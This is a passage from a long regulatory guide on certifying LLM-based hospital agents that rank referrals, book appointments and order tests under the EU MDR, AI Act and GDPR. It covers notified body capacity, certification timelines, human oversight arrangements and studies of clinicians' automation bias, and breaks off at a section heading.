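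On accuracy, for example, no standard limits the share of urgent referrals a triage agent may miss. The manufacturer in the earlier example chose a ceiling of 5% and would have to justify it, for instance with studies of how often doctors miss urgent referrals today. One notified body might accept 5% and another might require 2%. Team-NB expects the missing standards to make assessments more complex. The cheapest way to reduce this risk is to discuss the threshold with the notified body before the study starts, in what EU rules call a structured dialogue, because having a threshold rejected then costs far less than running a failed study.

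### How scarce notified bodies are

The most recent official survey reports MDR data as of 28 February 2026. The two figures on new clients and staff come from the previous survey, which used data to the end of December 2025.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies designated under the MDR | 52 |
| Applications since designation | 31,902 |
| Of these, applications to change an existing certificate | 9,724 |
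| Contracts signed | 20,698 |
| Certificates issued | 18,010 |
| Applications refused | 989 |
| Bodies taking new MDR clients | 48 of 52 |
| Staff working on assessments, including in vitro diagnostics | 4,897 full-time equivalents |

The gap of almost 14,000 between applications and certificates is a poor measure of the queue. Nearly a third of the applications concern changes to existing certificates, one application can lead to more than one certificate, and some manufacturers withdrew. The number of contracts has also been fairly flat since late 2025, partly because one notified body changed how it counts.

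Few manufacturers fail to find a notified body. When bodies refused applications, they cited lack of resources 30 times, devices outside their scope 156 times and incomplete files 131 times. Craven (2025) reported in *Convergence* that the consultant Bassil Akra had told a conference that finding a notified body was no longer a concern. BVMed counted 51 bodies in *Simplification* (2025), almost all of them authorised for medical software. A manufacturer of an ordinary class IIa diagnostic app has many bodies to choose from.

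The scarce resource is time. The survey asked each body how long a new certificate usually takes from signing the contract:

| Time to a new certificate | Quality system certificate only | Quality system and product certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% of bodies | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

The first column applies to class IIb agents and the second to class III agents. Class III can add half a year or more, which is a practical reason to settle the class early. The wait between application and contract adds two months or less in about two-thirds of cases, but more than three months in 18%.

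Notified bodies are responsible for only part of the wait. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), which summarises an earlier survey round, reported that 58% of the time was spent with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they receive are complete. At the end of 2025, 48 bodies reported that manufacturers ask to postpone submitting technical documentation, and nearly all of these said it disrupted their schedules. These figures come from notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming their clients, but an incomplete file is the one cause of delay that the manufacturer controls.

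Growth in certificates has slowed. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers 41 notified bodies, whose MDR certificates rose 44% in 2025, from 9,683 to 13,953, after doubling in 2024. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) cites a study for the Commission that attributes the slowdown to complex rules, which have led many companies to cut their product ranges. If so, the slowdown does not necessarily mean that notified bodies are short of staff.

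There is no reliable official figure for the cost of certification. At the end of 2025, only 16 of 53 notified bodies had a system that could report it, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. The European Commission has ordered every notified body to publish its median total cost each year, starting with a report due by 30 April 2028. That is too late for anyone aiming for August 2028, who will have to compare individual quotations.

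The survey also gives no figure for AI expertise, though it counts 854 full-time equivalents with clinical expertise. The number of assessment staff rose only 0.2% in the second half of 2025. BSI says it is already investing in AI skills, and warns that a forced designation deadline could lead to rushed work. Notified bodies also compete for staff with the companies they assess. At a 2025 conference, medical technology companies and others in the sector described trouble hiring software and AI specialists (RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025)). A language-model agent needs an assessor who understands both clinical triage and how a model can fail when a tool returns an error. Few people have both skills, and this shortage is likely to last longer than the shortage of designations.

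### New limits on how long an assessment may take

From 25 February 2027, notified bodies have to work within maximum times, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets for the MDR:

- 30 days from a complete application to a signed contract
- 120 days for the audit of the quality management system
- 90 days for the review of the technical documentation, in parallel with the audit under Annex IX
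- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate

The notified body has 140 days in total once the contract is in place. But the clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, up to four times during the audit and four times during the documentation review, and the regulation sets no maximum length for a stop. The body also cannot refuse a certificate merely because time has run out.

By a rough estimate, the limits might shorten certification by one to three months. If a certificate now takes 13 to 18 months and the notified body accounts for 42% of that, the body spends about 5.5 to 7.5 months on the file. Capping its share at 140 days, or about 4.6 months, would bring the total to roughly 12 to 15 months if the manufacturer's share stayed the same. The manufacturer could save more time by answering faster.

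Some notified bodies probably can't keep to the time limits. Notified bodies have raised concerns about having enough staff to meet them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The regulation also predates the July amendment and refers only to the MDR and the law on in vitro diagnostics. Because Article 43(3) makes the AI Act requirements part of the MDR assessment, the same limits should cover them, but a notified body that must do the added AI work in the same number of days may well argue that they don't.

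The limits do not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, so a manufacturer negotiating one in January 2027 could gain by waiting a few weeks. Under the same rules, the notified body must give a quotation that breaks down the costs, estimates possible extras and states a timeline. It must also warn the manufacturer before costs rise more than 10% above the estimate. The two can also agree on a rolling review, in which the manufacturer submits the technical documentation in parts. A rolling review suits an agent covered by both laws, because the manufacturer can submit the clinical and software parts first and the AI Act parts once the body is allowed to assess them.

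### Counting back from 2 August 2028

Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell a new class IIb agent that ranks outpatient referrals, and wants it certified under both laws by the time the high-risk rules take effect. The manufacturer aims for a certificate by 1 June 2028, which leaves two months to sign the declaration, register the product and install it.

If assessment takes the now usual 13 to 18 months, the manufacturer has to sign a contract with a notified body between December 2026 and May 2027. It has to apply about two months before signing, so the application dates for the slower half of that range have already begun. If the new limits work, a contract signed in March 2027 would be early enough even if assessment took 15 months. A class III agent assessed by one of the slower bodies, which take 19 to 24 months, would have needed a contract between June and November 2026.

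The clinical study and the tests come before any of this, so a company that has not started them is very unlikely to make the date. The legal dates around the assessment are these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Earliest start of AI Act designations, on Team-NB's estimate |
| 25 February 2027 | Maximum assessment times apply to contracts signed from now on |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory test environment running; Commission must specify which AI Act duties the product laws already cover |
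| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules probably start for emergency triage |
| 31 December 2027 | Transition ends for older devices in the highest classes |
| 28 January 2028 | Last day for MDR bodies to apply for AI Act designation |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for other medical devices |
| 31 December 2028 | Transition ends for the remaining older devices |

A notified body may lawfully wait until late January 2028 to apply for its AI Act designation, but by then a manufacturer aiming for August should be most of the way through its assessment. The timing is worse for emergency triage, because the rules probably apply eight weeks before the application deadline. Team-NB thinks the schedule is unlikely to hold and expects bottlenecks towards the end. It represents notified bodies and wanted more time, but these dates support its view.

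A manufacturer can reduce the risk by starting the work that does not depend on the notified body's AI Act designation. It can go through the MDR assessment now, prepare the AI Act documentation alongside it, and have the contract require the body to assess that documentation as soon as it is allowed to. If the AI Act assessment is delayed, the manufacturer will still have an MDR certificate, which is enough to put the agent on the market before 2 August 2028.

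### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to products on the market before the cut-off only if their design changes significantly afterwards. With the postponement, the cut-off for most medical devices is 2 August 2028. This protection applies to operators, including the hospital, so the hospital's duties as deployer of a high-risk system would not start either.

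This makes an early MDR certificate valuable, and some companies will surely rush to sell before August 2028 for that reason alone. The benefit will probably be limited, because an agent built on a language model changes often, and each new model or tool may count as a significant change that brings the agent under the AI Act. A company that freezes its agent to stay outside the Act also leaves existing errors in place.

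A high-risk system intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, the date set in the 2024 Act, however old the system is. Many public hospitals may count as public authorities, so an agent sold mainly to them would get about two years to comply, while the same agent in a private clinic could stay outside the rules indefinitely. A public hospital buying an agent in 2028 should ask the supplier to commit in the contract to certifying it under the AI Act by the 2030 deadline.

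### Older devices with deadlines of their own

Some triage and booking products were on the market before the MDR applied and still rely on the earlier directive. To keep selling them, their manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by 26 September 2024. For manufacturers that met both deadlines, the transition period ends on 31 December 2027 for the highest classes and on 31 December 2028 for others, including software that used to be class I but now needs a notified body.

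Many manufacturers are late. At the end of 2025, 22 of 52 notified bodies reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the devices they intended to certify, and none reported that every client had. A Commission official said in May 2025 that some manufacturers were still holding back their applications, and warned that the deadlines would probably not move again (RAPS (2025)). Notified bodies must also renew MDR certificates, which last at most five years. About 3,600 were issued between October 2022 and October 2023, so they will come up for renewal in the year to October 2028, when notified bodies will be taking on the first AI Act assessments.

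A manufacturer that has sold a symptom checker as class I since 2019, and now needs a class IIb certificate for it, can keep selling it until the end of 2028. If the software doesn't change, Article 111(2) of the AI Act should also keep it outside the high-risk rules. Adding a language model that books appointments and orders tests would be a significant change in design or intended purpose. That would end the MDR transition at once, so the new version would need an MDR certificate before its first sale. After 2 August 2028, the same change would probably also make the high-risk rules apply. It is safer for the company to certify the old product first and treat the agent as a new one.

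### Agents that hospitals make for themselves

A hospital that builds its own agent can avoid the notified body altogether. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that health institutions make and use in-house from most of the regulation, including conformity assessment and the CE marking. Besides the public declaration mentioned earlier, the hospital has to meet several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
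- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system, and not on an industrial scale.
- It can justify that no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its patients at an appropriate level of performance.
- It documents how it designed and made the device, and what the device can do.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects what goes wrong.

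The condition about equivalent devices will be the hardest to meet over time. Class IIb products for triage and patient follow-up already exist, and a hospital has to explain why they do not suit its patients. Lower cost would not be enough. A better reason might be that no certified product handles referrals in the hospital's second language, or for a rare group of diseases.

The ban on transfer means that a university hospital that builds a good referral agent cannot give it to the district hospital next door, even free of charge, if that hospital is a separate legal entity. If several hospitals want to use the same agent, one of them or an outside company must act as the manufacturer and take it through certification.

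It is unclear which procedure applies to an in-house agent that ranks emergency patients, which is still high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. The Act's amended Article 43(3) requires the provider of a system under both laws to follow the MDR's conformity assessment, but Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts in-house devices from it. The most sensible reading is that the hospital does the AI Act's internal check, the normal procedure for emergency triage software that is not a device. No outside assessor would then review software that decides who waits in the emergency department, so the hospital would do well to arrange a review voluntarily, for example by another hospital's medical physics or informatics team.

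### Testing under a regulator's eye

The AI Act also lets manufacturers try out a product before certification in a regulatory sandbox. This is a test environment run by an authority, where a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with that authority. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other member states. Tests can involve real patients, and data protection and other authorities must take part when the tests fall within their remit.

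A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face AI Act fines for what happens in the sandbox, though it remains liable for harm. When the company finishes, the authority gives it an exit report. Notified bodies should take this report into account, and it can speed up the assessment to some extent, but it does not replace the certificate. For the example agent, a sandbox would suit questions that standards do not yet cover, such as how to test the agent's behaviour when the appointment system fails.

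If a sandbox opens in August 2027, a company aiming for a certificate in June 2028 cannot wait to finish it before starting the conformity assessment. The company would have to do both at the same time and tell its notified body about the sandbox early on. Manufacturers also cannot use the EU-level sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may set up, because it covers only systems the Office supervises, which leaves out most AI in medical devices.

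The amendment also allows medical devices to be tested outside a sandbox. Article 60, which used to cover only the uses in Annex III, now includes products under Section A laws. The manufacturer needs a testing plan, and the test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. For a device, the plan also has to satisfy the MDR's rules on clinical investigations.

One condition of such a test, that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, matters particularly for agents. Staff can change an appointment back or correct a ranking if they notice the error in time, but they cannot undo a blood draw or a scan. While testing, a manufacturer would therefore probably have to hold each order until a clinician releases it.

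## Deciding what human oversight each action needs

A hospital could let the example agent order a scan only after a doctor approves it, or let it order the scan immediately, with a doctor finding out the next morning. The AI Act and the MDR leave much of this choice to the manufacturer and the hospital, but laws on radiation, the medical profession and data protection restrict it more.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is the central provision, and the July 2026 amendment did not change it. There is little official guidance on it so far. The European Commission has announced that guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements will follow those on classification. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own *Human oversight guideline*, based on the 2024 text. Otherwise, manufacturers have to rely on the wording of Article 14.

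### The five abilities in Article 14

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the manufacturer to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the agent must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A nurse who oversees the ranking of referrals should know which letters the agent handles badly, such as the letters from doctors writing in a second language in the invented test described earlier. The nurse also needs to notice when the agent's behaviour changes. If it normally ranks 15% of referrals as urgent and one Monday ranks only 5%, each ranking may look right on its own, so the screen also has to show the overall share.

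The people overseeing an agent must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 mentions in particular systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes an agent that drafts orders for a doctor to approve. Awareness is a rather weak safeguard, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In a hospital, the context includes how many orders are waiting and how many patients the doctor still has to see, and the manufacturer controls neither.

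Reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly. For the man with weight loss and anaemia, the word "urgent" alone gives a reviewer nothing to check. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of research on agents, lists the relevant evidence, the proposed action and any unresolved uncertainty as what a reviewer needs. For this referral, the agent could show the sentence about weight loss, the blood result and a note that it found no earlier scan. A fluent explanation from the model is less useful because it can sound just as convincing when the ranking is wrong.

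The people overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. With an agent, one correction may have to undo several actions. If a nurse changes a patient from "routine" to "urgent" after the agent has booked a slot three months away, the patient will still wait three months unless the appointment changes too.

Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene or stop it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts "in a safe state". An agent has to be designed for this. Suppose someone stops it after it has cancelled a patient's check-up but before it has booked a new date. The patient has no appointment, and nobody knows. A safe stop would complete or undo the step in progress and give a person a list of every unfinished task. In an emergency department, it also needs a nurse who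 can start ranking patients by hand straight away.

### What the manufacturer builds and what the hospital does

Under Article 14, the manufacturer can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. It has to work out these measures before it sells the product.

According to Recital 73, one of the AI Act's explanatory paragraphs, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An instruction to ask before ordering a scan does not meet this standard, because the model may fail to follow it. A login that lets the agent save draft scan requests but not send them does meet it. The survey of agent research describes a similar tool called Progent, which can end the run or refer the action to a person when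 an agent attempts something that Progent's policy forbids.

The hospital's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also:

- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
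- monitor the system, and suspend it if use according to the instructions may present a risk
- inform workers' representatives and the affected staff before it uses the system at work
- if it is a public authority, check that the system is in the EU database, and not use it if it is missing
- tell patients that it uses the system in decisions about them, if the system is on the Annex III list

The Act does not define "support", but it must surely include time. A doctor with the right training and authority but no time to review orders lacks that support. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume it documents their oversight. A rota would be better evidence, because it shows who was on duty, for which function and with how much time set aside.

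Under Article 26, the hospital can organise its own staff but cannot drop an oversight measure that the instructions require. If the instructions require a doctor to approve every order and the hospital switches on automatic approval, it breaches its duty to follow them and may also become the manufacturer of the changed version. The instructions may also require approval without accounting for the time it takes, so the manufacturer should state how many minutes per order it assumed. The hospital can then work out whether it has enough staff before it buys.

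### What the MDR asks for

The MDR has no article on human oversight, but it requires that the device's intended users can use it safely. According to MDCG, the manufacturer must eliminate or reduce the risks of use errors as far as possible, taking account of what users know and whether they need training. For the agent's screen, that means considering whether a tired nurse might misread "routine" as "reviewed", whereas the AI Act's oversight requirement concerns whether the nurse can tell that the agent is wrong and do something about it.

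MDCG accepts that manufacturers can treat human oversight as one of their risk controls. In the MDR's order of priority, telling clinicians in the manual to check every order counts only as information, the weakest kind of control. If the agent sometimes orders the same blood test twice, the manufacturer should make the software block duplicates before relying on doctors to catch them.

Human intervention can also be dangerous. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, whose software should not let anyone intervene at a critical moment if that would leave the patient at risk. The problem is milder for hospital agents, but if any member of staff can cancel an urgent blood test with one click, a clerk tidying up the order list can do as much harm as a wrong ranking. Only people who can judge the consequences should be able to override the agent, and the screen should show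 them what they are about to cancel.

### Whether a person has to approve every action

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, through measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action. One of the abilities it lists is reversing an output, which makes sense only if some outputs take effect before anyone has looked at them.

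Paragraph 5 supports this reading. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason, given in Recital 73, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. The legislators could have required such confirmation for other uses but did not, and they exempted some police and border work from it.

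Article 14 can make prior approval necessary for one of the agent's actions and unnecessary for another, and the manufacturer has to give its reasons for each. The overseer must be able to decide against using the system "in any particular situation", which for some actions requires hearing of the situation beforehand. Nobody can reverse a radiation dose, so prior approval is the only measure that gives the overseer any real control over a scan. For a follow-up appointment, a correction the next day gives the same control and takes much less effort.

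An assessor will find those reasons harder to check than most of the file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that standards and quality thresholds are easier to apply to documentation or accuracy than to effective oversight.

### Four ways to arrange oversight

**Approval before each action** means that the agent prepares an order and a clinician releases it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical language models, calls this "draft-and-queue" and describes it as the limit for supervised agents, which may prepare orders, messages and referrals but need a clinician's independent review to carry them out. Only this arrangement lets a person see every action before it affects a patient. However, it takes up the reviewer's time and makes the patient wait, and a long queue encourages reviewers to approve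 orders without reading them.

With a **cancellation delay**, the agent announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects. The delay should end just before the action becomes hard to undo. If nurses draw blood at six in the morning, staff have six hours to cancel a test ordered at midnight. Failures of this arrangement are hard to notice, because nobody can tell from the record whether a doctor agreed with the order or was asleep.

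**Review of exceptions.** The agent acts alone within set limits, and a person reviews anything outside them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that reorders supplies on its own but needs the procurement director's approval for a multi-year exclusive contract. If the agent's recent behaviour suggests a growing risk, the surrounding software can lower the threshold for review. The survey of medical models predicts a similar arrangement in healthcare, where agents would carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps under explicit policies and fine-grained access controls. The limits should not depend only on how confident the agent is, since its worst errors may be those it makes with high confidence.

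**Sampling afterwards** means that a person checks a random selection of completed actions. This takes the least time and shows whether the agent is getting worse over weeks. But the check comes too late to prevent errors for patients in the sample, and it doesn't catch errors outside the sample.

| Arrangement | Can staff undo the action? | How fast would harm follow? | Volume it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
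| Approval before each action | No, or only with difficulty | Any speed, if the patient can safely wait for the reviewer | Low |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | Yes, until a known moment | After the delay ends | Low to medium |
| Review of exceptions | Yes, for actions within the limits | Slowly within the limits, faster outside them | High |
| Sampling afterwards | Yes, easily | Slowly | Very high |

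Waiting for approval can also cause harm. A patient with suspected sepsis needs blood tests quickly, and a forty-minute wait for a doctor's approval may do more harm than an unnecessary blood draw. For urgent, low-risk tests, a short delay or a fixed limit can therefore be safer than requiring approval.

All four arrangements cover only what the agent did, so they miss what it failed to do. If the agent fails to order the blood test for heart damage for a patient with chest pain, there is no order to approve, cancel or sample. Such omissions were common in the simulated comparison described at the start. To catch them, someone has to review patients as well as orders, for instance by checking a list of everyone with chest pain who has not had that test.

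### Decisions that other laws reserve to people

**Radiation.** X-rays and CT scans expose patients to ionising radiation, and Directive 2013/59/Euratom limits who may decide on them. Its *Chapter VII Medical Exposures* requires member states to ensure that every individual exposure is justified in advance, considering its aim and the patient's characteristics. A practitioner, usually a radiologist, takes clinical responsibility for each exposure, and the referrer who asks for the scan also takes part in the justification, as national law specifies. Both must be health professionals, and the practitioner may delegate practical aspects only to individuals entitled to carry them out in a recognised specialty, so software cannot fill any of these roles.

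The agent can still prepare the decision. The directive requires the referrer and practitioner to look for earlier images and records where practicable, and the agent could collect them. The referrer or practitioner must also ask whether the patient is pregnant, unless the answer is obvious or irrelevant, and the agent could flag that nobody has asked. It could hold a scanner slot, as long as the scan does not go ahead until the professionals have decided. Ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging do not use ionising radiation, so the directive does not apply to them.

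**Acts reserved to health professionals.** EU member states organise their own medical care, and their rules differ. In France, a person who regularly takes part in making diagnoses without the required qualification practises medicine illegally. Dutch law reserves certain acts, including punctures, to listed professions, and others may perform them only on the instruction of an authorised professional. A laboratory assistant who draws blood in a Dutch hospital therefore needs such an instruction, and an order that the agent composed and sent by itself may not count as one. A doctor-signed protocol specifying which tests the agent may order for which patients is a stronger basis, though the hospital should have its own lawyers confirm it. These laws were written for people, mostly before agents existed, so there is little guidance on decisions made by software.

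**Automated decisions.** Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions.

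The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew strongly on it. It relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Under the judgment, a triage ranking can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved in the process. If a clerk books every patient according to the agent's urgency level, that level is the decision, as the score was in SCHUFA. The case is if anything clearer for a hospital, which both produces the ranking and acts on it, whereas SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A ranking that decides whether a patient with possible cancer waits one week or three months surely has a significant effect, while the choice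 between a Tuesday and a Thursday for a routine check-up does not.

Article 22 makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. For health data, paragraph 4 allows these exceptions only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law serving a substantial public interest. Hospitals usually process health data on the ground that they need it to provide care, which is not enough here. Consent is also difficult to rely on, because patients who refuse need another way to get a ranking, and emergency patients may be unable to consent freely. Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern children.

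Most hospitals will therefore want a person to make the decision. The EU's data protection authorities have held since 2018 that this person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that token involvement does not count. Reviewing only exceptions, or a sample afterwards, does not meet that standard for patients whose referral letters nobody reads. So the GDPR may require more human involvement in ranking referrals than the AI Act does.

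The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a separate reform of the EU's digital laws. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped that change. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until those negotiations finish, hospitals should plan around the current text.

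### Booking, triage and test ordering

The table suggests an arrangement for each of the example agent's actions. A hospital with different patients or staff could justify others.

| Action | Arrangement | Who oversees | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking by an urgency level that staff set | Exceptions, with samples | Booking clerk who knows the clinic's rules | To change any appointment |
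| Moving another patient's appointment | Delay until the patient gets the message; approval if the choice depends on the patient's condition | Booking clerk; a clinician if condition matters | To restore the old slot |
| Ranking emergency patients | The highest levels apply at once; a person confirms every lower one | Triage nurse on duty | To change the level and stop the agent |
| Ranking referrals | A person reads each letter before "routine" stands | Clinician from the specialty concerned | To change the level and ask the family doctor for more information |
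| Blood tests within a signed protocol | Delay or exceptions, with samples | Doctor responsible for the patient | To cancel or add tests |
| Blood tests outside the protocol | Approval | The same doctor | To reject or change the order |
| X-ray or CT scan | Approval, then justification | Referring doctor, then radiologist | To refuse the scan or choose another |

Booking carries the least risk for each patient, but *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners tightly limited AI autonomy even in administrative tasks and documentation. One participant warned that AI which wrote patient histories into permanent records without oversight would make "terrible mistakes" once the numbers were large enough. A booking agent that handles thousands of appointments a week works at that scale, so its exceptions should include anything unusual, such as a second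 postponement for the same patient.

For triage, the suggested rule lets the agent move a patient forward by itself, but only a person may confirm that someone can wait. Wrongly marking a patient as routine can be fatal, a far more serious error than wasting an appointment slot on someone who was not urgent. The rule leaves some doubt under the GDPR, because Article 22 does not exempt decisions that favour the patient, and moving one patient forward pushes others back. Having a clinician read each urgent letter the same day would remove most of that doubt.

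For test ordering, the manufacturer can make review easier by limiting what the agent can propose. The agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* chooses from a predefined set of options. At each stage, it records the evidence it had and the probability it gave each option, and the clinician can use that record to approve, modify or reject an order. The study did not measure how much work this review takes, leaving that to trials in real care.

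At every hour, someone on duty also needs the authority to stop each function. If only the head of IT has that authority and they work office hours, a fault at 2 a.m. will continue until morning. The senior nurse on the night shift is a better choice, provided they know how to stop the agent and will not have to justify a false alarm.

### How many hours of review

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the agent prepares 600 test orders a day and a doctor needs 45 seconds to approve each one. Review would take 7.5 hours a day, or 52.5 hours over seven days, which is about 1.4 full-time posts before holidays and sick leave.

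The average understates the reviewer's workload at the busiest time of day. If half the orders arrive between eight and noon, the reviewer gets 75 an hour, and reviewing them takes 56 minutes of every hour. Any interruption then creates a queue, and the doctors most likely to do the reviewing are on ward rounds at that time.

Now suppose fixed rules pick out the 60 riskiest orders, and the other 540 go ahead after a short delay. Reviewing the 60 at two minutes each takes two hours. Sampling 5% of the rest adds 27 orders and 54 minutes, for a total of just under three hours. Each order that a doctor sees gets more than twice as much attention.

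Whether reviewing only exceptions makes patients safer depends on how many of the wrong orders the rules pick out. Suppose 12 of the 600 orders are wrong, and 9 of those are among the 60 the doctor reviews. A doctor who spends two minutes on each of the 60 and catches 80% of the errors will stop about 7 wrong orders. A doctor who spends 45 seconds on each of the 600 and catches half of the errors will stop 6. If the rules picked out only 6 of the 12, reviewing exceptions would stop about 5 and would be the worse choice. A hospital should test the real catch rates rather than assume them.

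If 3 of the day's 540 orders are wrong, a random sample of 27 will include at least one of them on about one day in seven. Sampling would therefore reveal within a few weeks that the rules are letting errors through, but it would not be enough to protect the patients concerned.

By the same arithmetic, referral triage looks less attractive than it does in brochures. In the earlier example, the agent received 1,000 referrals a week and marked 150 as urgent. If a clinician takes one minute per letter and reads only the other 850, the work takes 14 hours and 10 minutes a week instead of 16 hours and 40 minutes, which saves two and a half hours. The main benefit is that the man with weight loss and anaemia gets his appointment on the day his letter arrives, even if the clinician would not have reached it until Thursday.

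## Testing whether the overseeing clinician catches errors

The staffing example used invented catch rates, and a manufacturer that counts human review as a risk control needs real ones. Published experiments give a rough idea of what to expect, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies use written cases. An overseer reviews a queue of orders between other tasks, so the manufacturer will also have to test its own reviewers.

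### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20.

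The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because doctors in the second group still got correct advice on three cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the doctors were free to ignore the AI and only about 70% in each group consulted it. A doctor who approves an agent's orders, by contrast, always has its proposal on the screen.

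Experience only partly helps clinicians catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. No hospital would keep a product that is wrong 30% of the time, but reviewers may do no better with an agent that errs in 2% of its orders, because they have much longer to get used to trusting it.

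People also defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer can spot the wrong patient's name at a glance, but has to read the history to judge whether a scan is necessary. Reviewers are therefore most likely to defer to the AI on the orders that most need review.

### Whether evidence and warnings help

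An AI's output can still mislead reviewers who see the evidence behind it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

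The doctor had initially been right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a doctor who was already wavering may have read the source more generously, so the citation may not have caused the change. The pattern still matters for referral triage, because an agent could rank the man with weight loss and anaemia as routine and accurately quote a sentence from his letter saying that he otherwise feels well.

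*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

An independent second opinion on the AI's answer may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, who again received deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the opinions of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. A manufacturer could put a similar rating beside each order, but a green light on a wrong order would give the reviewer another reason to approve it.

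Other evidence suggests that doctors at work may defer less than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted consultations as patients moved from primary to specialist care. The researchers looked for signs that doctors copied PreA's assessments and found that notes from consultations with and without it were nearly impossible to tell apart. But similar notes on average do not show whether a doctor would have caught a particular wrong assessment, which is what an overseer has to do.

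### How clinicians check drafts

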